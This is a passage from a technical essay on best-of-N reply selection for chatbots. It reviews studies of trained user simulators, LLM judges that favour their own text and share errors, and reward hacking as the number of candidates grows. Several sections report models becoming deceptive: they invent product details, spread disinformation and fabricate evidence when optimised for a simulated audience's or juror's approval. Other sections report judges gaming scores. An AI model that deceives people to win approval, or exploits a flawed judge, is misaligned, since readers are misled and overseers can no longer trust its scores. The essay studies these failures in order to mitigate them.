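where $\alpha_i$ is the appeal of the article and $\ell_{ij}$ is the model's score for the headline. If $\alpha_i=-5$, headlines with scores of 0 and 1 get predicted click rates of 0.7% and 1.8%. At $\alpha_i=-4$, the rates are 1.8% and 4.7%. Like a generous audience, a popular article raises every rate without changing which headline wins, so the model doesn't credit the headline for the article's appeal.

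Qwen3-8B picked the right headline 53.7% of the time when asked which one it would click. After training on clicks, it was right 87.4% of the time with one method and 86.5% with another that used click shares, a difference within the margin of error. A trained model with 0.6 billion parameters reached 83.2%. Claude Opus 5.5, a far stronger model, reached 72.1% with a prompt alone, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 reached 71.2% when shown ten similar solved examples for each pair.

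Question marks were one source of error. Headlines with a question mark tended to lose with real readers, but the untrained Qwen model preferred them. Opus disfavored them too, but less than half as strongly as real readers did.

Training helped much less with predicting some other behaviour. Given a reader's history, prompted Sonnet picked the news story the reader had clicked in 38.6% of cases, and the trained Qwen model did so in 38.1%. In pairwise comparisons of how long people watched a video, the trained model was right only about 56% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. But given descriptions of the frames, it predicted likes on 200 new short videos with 78% accuracy, compared with 58% for Sonnet.

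Chatbot developers would find it hard to collect data as clean as Upworthy's. They could show different drafts to different users, but two users rarely send the same message after the same conversation. Ratings of whole conversations are easier to get, and training also seems to help simulators match them. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) reports that trained simulators' ratings correlated better with users' own ratings than prompted simulators' did, on 909 conversations about mathematics tutoring and document writing.

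### Is pleasing the audience the right aim?

A model that predicted clicks perfectly would still choose a misleading headline if more people clicked it, so simulating audiences more accurately doesn't solve this problem and could make it worse.

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) studied what happens when models compete for a simulated audience's approval. Two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. Each model wrote two versions of each item. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 people with different biographies, who each explained what they thought and chose one version.

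The researchers trained each model on the versions that the majority preferred. In a variant called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's thoughts. They then compared the trained model's messages with the original model's, and had GPT-4o check both for false or harmful content. These are the results for text feedback, where a gain of 5 points means winning 55% of head-to-head votes:

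| Task | Model | Gain in win rate | Type of false content | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | +0.5 points | Misrepresenting the product | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | +5.9 points | Misrepresenting the product | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | +3.0 points | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | +4.9 points | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
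| Social media | Qwen | +7.5 points | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | +2.4 points | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

In one case, the trained model advertised a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material. In another, it changed the death toll of a bombing from "at least 78" to 80. Populist rhetoric in Qwen's campaign statements rose from 26.7% to 29.9%, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour in its posts rose from 1.6% to 1.9%. This happened even though the prompts instructed the models to stick to the facts.

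The abstract makes the trade-off look neater than it is. It pairs a 6.3% rise in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in votes with 22.3% more disinformation, but the figures in each pair come from different models or training methods. The underlying rates are also low, so Qwen's 40% rise in misrepresentation amounts to about four extra pitches in 1,024. Qwen's increase in disinformation on the social media task is much larger, at about 32 extra posts, but Llama's disinformation fell on the same task.

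El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Misrepresentation and populism rose again, by 18% and 19% on average. Disinformation in campaign statements didn't rise on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. *Training For Engagement Can Degrade Alignment* (2026), an outside commentary, describes it as a significant limitation that a few personas played by a model stand in for large human audiences.

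In the one case that El and Zou checked with real people, participants preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), almost the same as the simulated rate of 55.9%. So a simulated audience can be accurate enough to make a model more persuasive while also making it slightly less honest.

*Moloch's Bargain* covers training on simulated choices rather than ranking drafts at reply time, but each training example began with a simulated audience choosing between two drafts, which is best-of-N with $N=2$. If 2% of drafts contain a false claim and the audience prefers such a draft to one without a false claim 60% of the time, about 2.4% of the selected replies will contain one. Ranking alone doesn't raise the rate further, because the next batch comes from the same model, but training on the selected replies can make false claims more common in the drafts themselves.

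Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, found a much larger effect with stronger training. Small Qwen models played the prosecutor in historical trials from London's Old Bailey, and reinforcement learning rewarded them mainly for moving a simulated juror towards conviction. Each case had a fixed list of evidence, which made invented claims easier to detect. When the juror started out doubtful, these claims rose from about one per trial to more than six.

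Honest methods such as logical argument were also associated with larger changes in the juror's belief, but the reward didn't distinguish between honest and dishonest persuasion. Telling the model which strategies were acceptable, training it on a few honest examples and penalising dishonest ones best balanced persuasion and honesty. A reader who doesn't know the facts can't mark down a convincing false claim, however accurately the model simulates that reader, so a generate-and-rank system could similarly check each draft for unsupported claims before simulating the audience's reaction.

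## When the judge shares the writer's errors and tastes

A model that checks its own drafts for false claims relies on the same training that produced those claims. This can cause two faults. Self-preference is when a judge rates its own text above equally good text by others. Shared error is when a judge accepts a mistake because it would make the same mistake itself. A model can have either fault without the other. It might favor its own style but still catch a wrong date, or it might treat all authors alike and miss the wrong date in everyone's text.

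### Does a model favour its own writing?

Most later studies respond to *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024). The researchers had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model summarise 2,000 news articles that already had human-written summaries. They then showed each model pairs of summaries, one of them its own, and asked which was better and which it had written. They presented each pair in both orders and averaged the results.

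All three models did better than chance at recognising their own summaries. GPT-4 was right 73.5% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The models also favoured their own summaries, which can be shown without knowing which summaries were better. If two models agreed on quality, the rates at which each preferred its own summaries to the other's would add up to 100%. Suppose GPT-4 prefers its own summaries to GPT-3.5's 70% of the time, and GPT-3.5 prefers its own to GPT-4's 60% of the time. The total is 130%, so at least one of them is favouring itself. The totals in the experiment were above 100%.

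Panickssery and colleagues tested whether models prefer their own text because they recognise it by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries. Training on 500 articles raised recognition accuracy above 90%. Across the fine-tuned models, self-preference rose roughly linearly with self-recognition. Models fine-tuned on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels, followed the same trend.

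The researchers acknowledge that this doesn't prove causation, because fine-tuning could change both abilities through some third factor. When the prompt attributed each summary to the wrong author, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to the summary labelled as their own on one set of articles. The labels made no clear difference on the other set, or to Llama 2 on either set.

### Are they right to prefer themselves?

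A strong model should often prefer its own answers, because they are often better. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, therefore used mathematics, factual questions and programming, where answers can be checked for correctness. Eleven models compared their own answers with those of seven others. On mathematics problems where exactly one of the two answers was right, Qwen2.5-72B was correct in 97% of the cases where it chose its own.

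When the model's own answer was the wrong one, the model still chose it 86% of the time. Most of its choices of its own answer can still be correct, because a strong model is seldom the one that is wrong. Suppose that in 100 such comparisons the model's own answer is right 94 times, and it picks that answer in 92 of them. In the other six, it picks its own wrong answer five times. Then it is correct in 92 of the 97 times it picks its own answer, or 95%. Larger models in the study made fewer mistakes, but when they were wrong, they tended to choose their own answer more often.

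Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that a judge that prefers its own wrong answer isn't necessarily favouring itself. If a model got a question wrong, it probably finds the question hard, so it may also be bad at judging anyone's answers to it. As a control, they replace the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer and leave everything else the same. They count as self-preference only the extra support the judge gives its own wrong answer compared with the other model's. For open-ended tasks, where no answer is strictly wrong, they had other models decide which response was worse.

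Here are some of their results. The last column is the difference from the control, in percentage points:

| Judge | Task | Support for its own worse answer | Extra support because it is its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Mathematics | 54.1% | +20.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Mathematics | 28.3% | −2.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Factual questions | 65.4% | +23.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Following instructions | 39.1% | +6.8 |
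| Gemma-2-9B | Following instructions | 43.5% | +22.9 |
| GPT-4 | News summaries (CNN/Daily Mail) | 49.2% | −17.8 |

Over 37,448 comparisons, the control accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods would have reported. On the same kind of news summaries that started the debate, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 gave their own worse summaries less support than other models' worse summaries. But the results varied widely around the average. Several of the bigger models still showed a bias of around 20 points, although Qwen2.5-72B's figure for mathematics comes from only 20 problems.

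I find this control convincing as a test of favouritism, but it offers little reassurance about generate-and-rank. A wrong answer is just as bad for the user whether the judge chose it through favouritism or lack of knowledge. The 89.6% that the control removes includes every case in which the judge accepted a wrong answer because it lacked the knowledge to reject it, and a model ranking its own drafts will have the same problem.

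### Rubrics and hidden names

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested whether judges still favor their own answers when asked narrower questions. They had 12 models judge answers against checklists of yes/no criteria. In two of the tests, a program could verify each criterion, such as whether a text contains no commas or whether code passes a particular test. For criteria that an answer had failed, they measured how often the judge wrongly marked them as passed. They divided this rate for the judge's own answers by the rate for answers from unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

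On simple instructions, 11 of the 12 ratios were above 1, but only two were statistically significant. On code, most were significantly above 1, and GPT-5's was 20. GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge of code, with 97% of its verdicts correct. It rarely passed other models' faulty code, so a modest number of errors on its own code produced a large ratio. GPT-5 should also find the code it gets wrong hardest to judge, which is the objection Roytburg and colleagues raised. Pombal and colleagues report that the bias persisted when they controlled for difficulty and the quality of the judge. On HealthBench, a test of medical chat with more subjective criteria, self-preference shifted models' scores by up to 10 points.

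*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) also tests models on medical questions. Eight recent models each answered 620 questions from practising doctors, then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing which model wrote them. A model's bias is how many places higher it ranks its own answer than the other seven models do on average. If the others put an answer fourth on average and its author puts it third, the bias is one place. Because this compares different judges on the same answer, a model isn't counted as biased just because it writes good answers and ranks them highly.

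All eight models favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places out of a possible seven. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest bias, at 2.94 places, and Qwen 3.8 27B the smallest, at 0.32. Claude Opus 5's bias of 0.97 was close to the most it could have had, because the other judges already ranked its answers about second on average, and Opus nearly always ranked them first.

Removing the scoring criteria barely changed the average bias, which was 1.26 places on a sample of 100 questions. Hiding the authors' names didn't reduce it either. On 200 questions, the bias was 1.24 places with names hidden and 1.15 when the judges knew which answer was theirs, so they must be responding mostly to the text.

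A model could prefer its own answers for their content as well as their style. A model that favors a certain drug as the best treatment will recommend it and then rank that answer highly, while other judges may disagree. The measure counts this as self-preference whether or not the model is right about the drug. Doctors hadn't finished reviewing the answers in Ansari and colleagues' study, so we can't tell from it how often the model was right.

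Judging responses on one quality at a time, such as accuracy or clarity, may slightly reduce a model's bias towards its own responses. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested 20 models on pairs of responses that two other models had scored within 0.25 points of each other out of 10. Some judges that were good at telling strong responses from weak ones still favoured their own in these near-ties. Judging one quality at a time cut the bias by 31.5% on average. But the two scoring models typically differed by 0.54 points on the same response, so many of the pairs may not have been equal in quality.

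### What goes into a judge's score

To see which of these faults matter when a model ranks its own drafts, it helps to split the judge's score for candidate $i$ into parts:

$$s_i = \hat q_i + b\,o_i + f_i + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $\hat q_i$ is the quality the reply would have if everything the model had learned were true. It equals the true quality $q_i$ unless a false belief affects the estimate. The bonus for the judge's own text is $b$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the judge wrote the candidate and 0 otherwise. The term $f_i$ is a bonus for familiar-sounding text, whoever wrote it, and $\varepsilon_i$ is random noise.

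Researchers measure familiarity with perplexity, which is $e^{-a}$, where $a$ is the text's average log-likelihood per token, so more predictable text has lower perplexity. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) reports that GPT-4 favoured low-perplexity summaries more strongly than human experts did. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) found that judges favoured low-perplexity responses too strongly whether or not the comparison included their own response. Part of what looks like self-preference may therefore be a preference for predictable text, since a model's own text is usually predictable to it.

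If the judge wrote all the candidates, every one of them gets the same bonus $b$, so it can't change which one wins. The other terms can. Suppose a parent writes, "My son has a nosebleed. What should he do?" The standard advice is to lean forward and pinch the soft part of the nose, but this model has learned the old mistake of tilting the head back. It writes three drafts, and all the numbers are invented:

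| Draft | True quality | Quality as judged | Own-text bonus | Familiarity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. "Tilt his head back." | 2.0 | 7.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 9.5 |
| B. "Tilt his head back and pinch the soft part of his nose for ten minutes." | 4.0 | 8.0 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 9.3 |
| C. "He should lean forward and pinch the soft part of his nose for ten minutes." | 9.0 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 6.2 |

The parent gets A, the worst of the three. Removing the own-text bonus lowers every score by one, so the ranking stays the same. Removing the familiarity term would make B the winner, which is slightly better advice. Only correcting the false belief puts C first, with 10.2 against 5.3 for B and 4.0 for A.

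Scoring each draft several times wouldn't help, because averaging removes only the noise. A majority vote would fail too, since two of the three drafts contain the mistake. This is typical, because the same false belief makes the wrong advice common among the drafts and leads the judge to score it highly.

The bonus may vary between drafts. If it depends on how recognisable a draft is, drafts in the model's most typical style get a larger bonus, and it acts like the familiarity term. The judge would then favour predictable replies, as ranking by probability does. The size of this effect among drafts from a single model is unknown, because the perplexity studies compared texts from different sources.

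The bonus matters again once the pool includes text by someone else, such as a stock reply written by staff, a passage copied from a website or a draft from another model. Suppose the model's own draft has a quality of 7.0 and a nurse's reply has a quality of 7.5. If the judge adds a bonus of 1.0 to the model's draft, that draft wins 8.0 to 7.5, and the judge's preference for familiar text probably widens the gap. A company that adds expert-written replies to the pool could find that the judge rarely picks them.

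### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared models' wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared errors more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

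The researchers also used the strongest models' answers as the answer key for the others. Each judge overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, because it counted their wrong answers as correct when they matched its own. A model graded against its own answers would always score 100%, however many were wrong.

When models judge solutions through reasoning instead, the pattern is similar but less extreme. Lu and colleagues found that self-judging helped less than using another model, and that a judge accepted more wrong answers the more its own solutions resembled the writer's. Models that were better at solving problems accepted more of their own wrong answers, but slightly fewer wrong answers from other model families. Judging also helped less on factual questions than on mathematics and logic.

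Sometimes a model has the knowledge and doesn't use it. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed identical errors either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply. If a user wrote that 1 + 1 is 3, the model corrected it. If the same statement appeared as the model's own answer, the model often just stopped there. The blind spot is

$$1-\frac{P(\text{correct answer}\mid\text{error in own reply})}{P(\text{correct answer}\mid\text{error in user's message})}$$

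so a model that recovers from 80% of the user's errors and 28% of its own has a blind spot of 65%. The average across 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3%, so the models must often have been able to recover.

However, Tsui planted those errors. In a second test, models were shown their own real mistakes, presented as if they came from the user, and caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. This test is much closer to the judge's task in generate-and-rank, and the result suggests that most natural errors come from limits in the model's knowledge or reasoning, at least at that moment.

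A model can still usefully choose among its own drafts. *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (2025) reports that models typically did better when they picked from several of their own responses than when they gave just one. Many errors are slips that appear in only some drafts, and a judge can catch those. Misconceptions are harder to catch because they appear in most of the drafts and the judge shares them.

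### Using a different model as the judge

The obvious remedy is to give the judging to another model. How much this helps depends on how often both models accept the same false claim. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write this as

$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors. The first term is the overlap we would get by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from making similar mistakes.

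Suppose each of two models accepts 20% of false claims. If the second is an exact copy of the first ($\rho = 1$), both accept the same 20%. Using one kind of probe on the models' activations, Gorbett and colleagues found an average correlation of $\rho = 0.36$ for pairs from the same family and $\rho = 0.26$ for pairs from different families. The share of false claims that both models accept is 9.8% at the first correlation and 8.2% at the second. So most of the benefit in this example comes from switching to a different model, even one from the same family, and choosing one from another family adds only 1.6 points. If the model from the other family accepts 25% of false claims instead of 20%, the share that both accept rises to 9.5%.

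The measured benefit of changing families was just as small. With that probe, both models accepted 9.8% of false claims when they came from the same family and 8.9% when they came from different families. With another kind of probe, the figures were 8.4% and 8.9%, so pairs from different families did slightly worse. This doesn't quite contradict Lu and colleagues, who got the largest gains from judges in other families. Their judges assessed worked solutions, which give a different model more to disagree with than a single true-or-false claim does.

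*Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) also supports using a judge from another family. In its experiments, one model answers, a reviewer accepts or rejects the answer, and the first model revises it. As its own reviewer, the model caught the most errors, but it also rejected 35% of its correct answers, and its accuracy didn't rise significantly. It made 6.6 rejections for each useful repair, compared with 2.3 for a reviewer from another family. That reviewer produced the study's only significant gain.

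The wrongful rejections did little damage there because the model usually gave the same correct answer again. Of 18 correct answers it rejected, it changed three, all for the worse. A generate-and-rank filter would have discarded all 18, so an overcritical judge could do more harm when filtering replies than when revising them.

### Do panels of judges help?

A panel of several models might cancel out individual quirks. But Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that nine strong models from seven families carried much less information than nine independent judges would. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and the correct label was the majority view of 100 people. If $k$ judges have an average error correlation of $\bar\phi$, the effective number of independent votes is

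$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise that number above about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time.

On the first dataset, the panel's accuracy was 72.0%, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. On two other datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Comparing panels with the best judge makes them look worse than they are, because a developer may not know in advance which judge is best. The nine judges' average accuracy on the first dataset was about 67.5%, so the panel beat a judge picked at random by about 4.5 points on average. Some of the shared errors may also be cases where people disagreed.

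*SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labelling data for online shops, reports a more positive result. Its 21 combinations of models and prompts were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, but the panel still beat every individual judge. Errors correlated at 0.53 within model families and 0.34 across them, so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt.

Panels also reduce self-preference. Pombal and colleagues combined the largest judge from each of five families by majority vote. This reduced the bias but did not remove it, and accuracy stayed the same or rose. The reduction makes sense because the writer's own model has only one vote in five. The vote would not correct a false belief common to the training data of all five models. Even a different kind of judge may share the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested a commercial decision model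 built specifically for such verdicts and found that ordinary language-model judges repeated nearly all of its confident errors.

For a chatbot, two or three good judges from different model families probably provide most of the benefit of a larger panel. But even a panel that small gives up an advantage of self-judging, which needs only one model.

### Starting a fresh conversation

A cheaper option is to keep the same model but show it the draft in a new conversation, without the history that led to it. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, tried this with 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts, each containing five planted errors. Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed each piece in several ways. The table gives F1 scores, where higher is better:

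| Review | F1 |
|---|---|
| New conversation with only the finished piece | 28.6% |
| Same conversation, one review | 27.1% |
| New conversation with the piece and the original request | 23.8% |
| Same conversation, second review after a first | 21.7% |

Reviewing in a new conversation was clearly better than reviewing a second time in the old one, but its lead over a single review could easily have been due to chance. Song withdrew the paper's original claim of a significant lead after finding that one set of the single-review results couldn't be verified. Even the best method found only about 27% of the errors.

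Judging in a fresh conversation should help most with bias caused by the layout of the prompt, such as the self-attribution bias that can let unsafe drafts through a filter. It can't supply missing knowledge, so the model that recommends tilting the head back will probably recommend it in every conversation. In chat, the judge also needs the user's messages to tell whether a reply fits, so the system can leave out the developer's writing instructions and any reasoning behind the draft, but not much more.

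### Bringing in outside evidence

The most promising remedy for misconceptions is to give the judge information that didn't come from the model. In the nosebleed example, the system could search for first-aid advice and put the page it finds into the judge's prompt. The judge then has to compare each draft with the page, which is easier than recalling the right answer. If it follows the page, it will choose draft C.

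*Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) gives a small hint that judges are better at checking whether a supplied text supports an answer than whether the answer is correct. It describes an assistant that answers students' questions about university policy using retrieved documents. GPT-5.4, which saw the retrieved text, and human raters both scored the answers from 0 to 2. GPT-5.4's average score was only 0.035 points above the humans' for support, but 0.202 points above theirs for correctness. Agreement on individual answers was moderate for support and slight for correctness. A supported answer can still be wrong if the retrieved page is outdated.

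If no source is available, the system can still ask the judge about both a claim and its opposite. In an example from Gorbett and colleagues, a model judges separately whether 61 is less than 72 and whether it is more. If the judge says yes to both, the system can tell that one answer is wrong without knowing which. Corrected for models' tendency to say yes, the check exposed 30% to 78% of the false claims that two models had both accepted in their written answers. But it misses a judge that is consistently wrong, such as the nosebleed model, which would confidently accept one claim and reject the other.

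For code, the system can run each candidate to check whether it works, so the judge's opinion matters much less. But if the same model writes the tests after misreading the user's request, a faulty program may pass them all. Tests supplied by the user avoid this problem, as does comparing the output with real data. Most conversational replies have no equivalent check. For example, a search can show whether a reply gives the right treatment for a nosebleed, but not whether it is too blunt for a worried parent.

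## What happens as the number of candidates grows

Scoring errors can lead a judge to choose the wrong reply even when there are only two candidates. These errors matter more as the number of candidates grows, because the top-scoring reply is increasingly likely to be one the judge has overrated. Economists call this the winner's curse. When nobody at an auction knows exactly what an item is worth, the highest bidder tends to be someone who overestimated it.

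Suppose a model's drafts have an average quality of 5, and the judge's score is the true quality plus a random error that averages zero. Quality and error both follow a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with a standard deviation of 1. The winning draft then looks like this on average:

| N | Score | True quality | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 6.46 | 5.73 | 0.73 |
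| 16 | 7.50 | 6.25 | 1.25 |
| 400 | 9.20 | 7.10 | 2.10 |

The judge isn't biased towards any draft, so the overestimate comes entirely from picking the highest score. More drafts still help here, but a developer who looked only at the scores would think 400 drafts had improved the replies by 4.2 points, twice the real gain.

### Why rare, large errors matter most

Whether quality keeps rising depends on how often the judge makes very large errors. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) analyzed the case where errors are unrelated to quality. In a simple version, half of all drafts are good (quality 1), half are bad (quality 0), and the judge's score is the quality plus an error. The table shows the chance that a draft with a given score is good under three error distributions. Large errors are rarest under the Gaussian, more common under the Laplace, and most common under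 the heavy-tailed Cauchy.

| Score | Gaussian errors | Laplace errors | Cauchy errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 73% | 67% |
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 71% |
| 3 | 92% | 73% | 67% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 60% |
| 10 | over 99% | 73% | 55% |

A bad draft needs an error of 10 to score 10, while a good one needs an error of only 9. If the errors are Gaussian, an error of 10 is thousands of times rarer than an error of 9, so a draft that scores 10 is almost certainly good. If they are Cauchy, an error of 10 is only about a fifth rarer, so the score is only weak evidence that the draft is good. With 400 drafts and Cauchy errors, the top score is typically around 184, and a draft with that score is good 50.3% of the time, which is about as often as if the system had written only one draft.

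Gui and colleagues prove that, when quality is measured on a limited scale, the winner's quality approaches the maximum as $N$ grows if the scoring errors are Gaussian, levels off if they are Laplace, and eventually returns to the average of a random draft if they are heavy-tailed. Squeezing the scores into a range such as 0 to 1 doesn't change which draft wins, because best-of-N uses only their order.

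Even Gaussian errors can make selection worse than random if the judge is more erratic about bad drafts than good ones, as in the safety-hacking simulation. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) gives a rough formula for when this starts to matter. Suppose the average score of right answers is higher by $a$, but the standard deviation of wrong answers' scores is larger by $b$. The best wrong answer then catches up with the best right one at about

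$$N^* = e^{a^2/(2b^2)}$$

If the standard deviations differ by 0.5, $N^*$ is about 7 when the averages differ by 1 and about 3,000 when they differ by 2. A moderately better judge can therefore remove a problem that occurs at ordinary values of $N$, but small errors in estimating these differences also make the formula nearly useless for setting $N$.

### How far selection moves the replies

Researchers often measure the strength of selection by how much it changes the distribution of replies, usually with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. To compute it, they divide the probability that the system shows a reply by the probability that the model writes that reply in a single draft, then average the logarithm of this ratio over the replies shown. The KL divergence is zero if selection changes nothing, and it is measured in nats if the logarithm is natural.

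For best-of-N, the usual formula is

$$\log N-\frac{N-1}{N}$$

Each draft's score determines its percentile $u$, which lies between 0 and 1. A single draft is equally likely to land anywhere in this range, while the percentile of the highest-scoring of $N$ drafts has density $Nu^{N-1}$. The average of $\log(Nu^{N-1})$ over these winners is $\log N + (N-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u]$. Since $\mathbb{E}[\log u] = -1/N$, this equals $\log N - (N-1)/N$.

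The formula gives 1.8 nats for $N = 16$, 2.0 for $N = 20$ and 5.0 for $N = 400$. In ratio terms, a typical shown reply is about 6, 8 and 150 times as likely as it would be in a single draft.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound on the divergence. For example, if a model can give just two replies, each half the time, selection can at most raise the probability of one of them from 50% to 100%. The true divergence then never exceeds $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is nearly exact when a batch is unlikely to contain identical drafts, which is normal for replies of more than a few words. But it counts two wordings of the same idea as different replies, so it can overstate how much the content changes. Its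 value also doesn't depend on how well the model judges the replies.

The best-known experiment with this measure is in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Gao, Schulman and Hilton. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters and trained other reward models to imitate it. When they selected replies with the imitations, the gold score at first rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, then fell.

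Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add the amount of training data for the judge. In their theory, the achievable gain grows like

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the judge and $K$ is the KL divergence. Beyond some point, more drafts are wasted unless the judge has also seen more data. They tested the dependence on data with up to 300,000 comparisons and 8,192 drafts per prompt, and it fitted the best results well. The returns to data are slow, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%.

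Best-of-N seems to avoid an extreme failure of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, in which a model can in theory earn an enormous score while barely changing or improving. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that, for a broad class of score distributions, the winning score under best-of-N can grow only about as fast as a power of $\log N$. This limits how inflated the score can get, but quality may still fall.

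### The hacking threshold

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) defines the hacking threshold as the point beyond which true quality falls even though the judge's score and the KL divergence keep rising. For best-of-N, the threshold is a number of candidates, $N$.

Their main theorem is that, as selection gets stronger, expected true quality follows one of four patterns: steady improvement, improvement then decline, decline then improvement, or steady decline. The theorem requires that stronger selection always shifts probability towards higher scores, in a precise sense that best-of-N satisfies. True quality must also have upper and lower limits, but the theorem makes no other assumption about how quality relates to the score.

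That last claim is too broad. Suppose the only good drafts are between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the judge's scores or in the top 1%. The chance of showing a good draft is 21% with one draft, 22% with two, 9% with eight and 63% with 100, so the curve has at least two turning points. The proof applies a result about a fixed function to one that changes with $N$. Gui and colleagues prove a weaker version, in which the curve of expected quality against $N$ can't have more turning points than the curve of true quality against score percentile. If true quality rises with the score and then falls near the top, which is the case people usually worry about, the curve against $N$ has at most one peak.

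To find the peak, Khalaf and colleagues propose a method called HedgeTune. The developer collects drafts that have both a judge's score and a trusted rating, converts the scores to percentiles and estimates the average true quality $r(u)$ at each percentile $u$. The best $N$ is where a small increase would make no difference:

$$\int_0^1 r(u)\,(1+N\ln u)\,u^{N-1}\,du=0$$

For example, suppose a judge ranks drafts perfectly except that the top 1% are worthless. A draft at percentile $u$ has quality $u$ if $u$ is below 0.99 and zero otherwise. The winner's expected quality is

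$$\frac{N}{N+1}\,(0.99)^{N+1}$$

This value is 0.49 for one draft, peaks at 0.81 for nine or ten (the equation gives a best $N$ of about 9.5), and drops to 0.36 for 100. Yet this judge would rank 98% of random pairs correctly, so it would look excellent on an ordinary accuracy test.

HedgeTune found the peak in an artificial test where Khalaf and colleagues deliberately made the judge wrong about its highest-scoring replies. In a more realistic test, they trained small reward models, with 44 million parameters each, as judges to imitate a larger reward model that served as the true standard. They scored 12,600 replies to each of 800 prompts. With some judges, reply quality rose and then fell as $N$ grew, and an ordinary search over values of $N$ found the peak. Other judges disagreed with the larger model from the start, and the best choice was to ignore them. All of these judges were far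 smaller than any a chatbot developer would use today, so the results are weak evidence of how common the problem is.

### How often quality falls in practice

Gui and colleagues looked for declines in accuracy with 13 reward models on five kinds of task with checkable answers, using 32 responses per prompt. In six of the 65 combinations of model and task, all in programming, responses in the top eighth of scores were worse than average. With one model, Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy peaked at two responses and had fallen 5.9 percentage points by 32. With three others, accuracy fell as soon as there was a second response, and by 32 it was 7.6 to 17.1 points lower than with a single response.

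In a separate test with 256 answers per mathematics problem, none of four reward models caused a statistically clear decline in accuracy when given the question and answer in the usual format. One of them, Tulu, did cause a clear decline when given only the answers. Accuracy then peaked at $N = 4$ and was 6 points lower at $N = 256$.

So a decline is far from inevitable at the values of $N$ a chatbot is likely to use. But these tasks have right answers, so results on them are weak evidence of how a judge behaves when it compares two pieces of advice.

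### Pessimistic selection

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) explains the trade-off through coverage, a number $C$ that is lower when the model already writes good replies more readily. If 5% of a model's drafts are good and the ideal system would show one of those at random, $C$ is 20.

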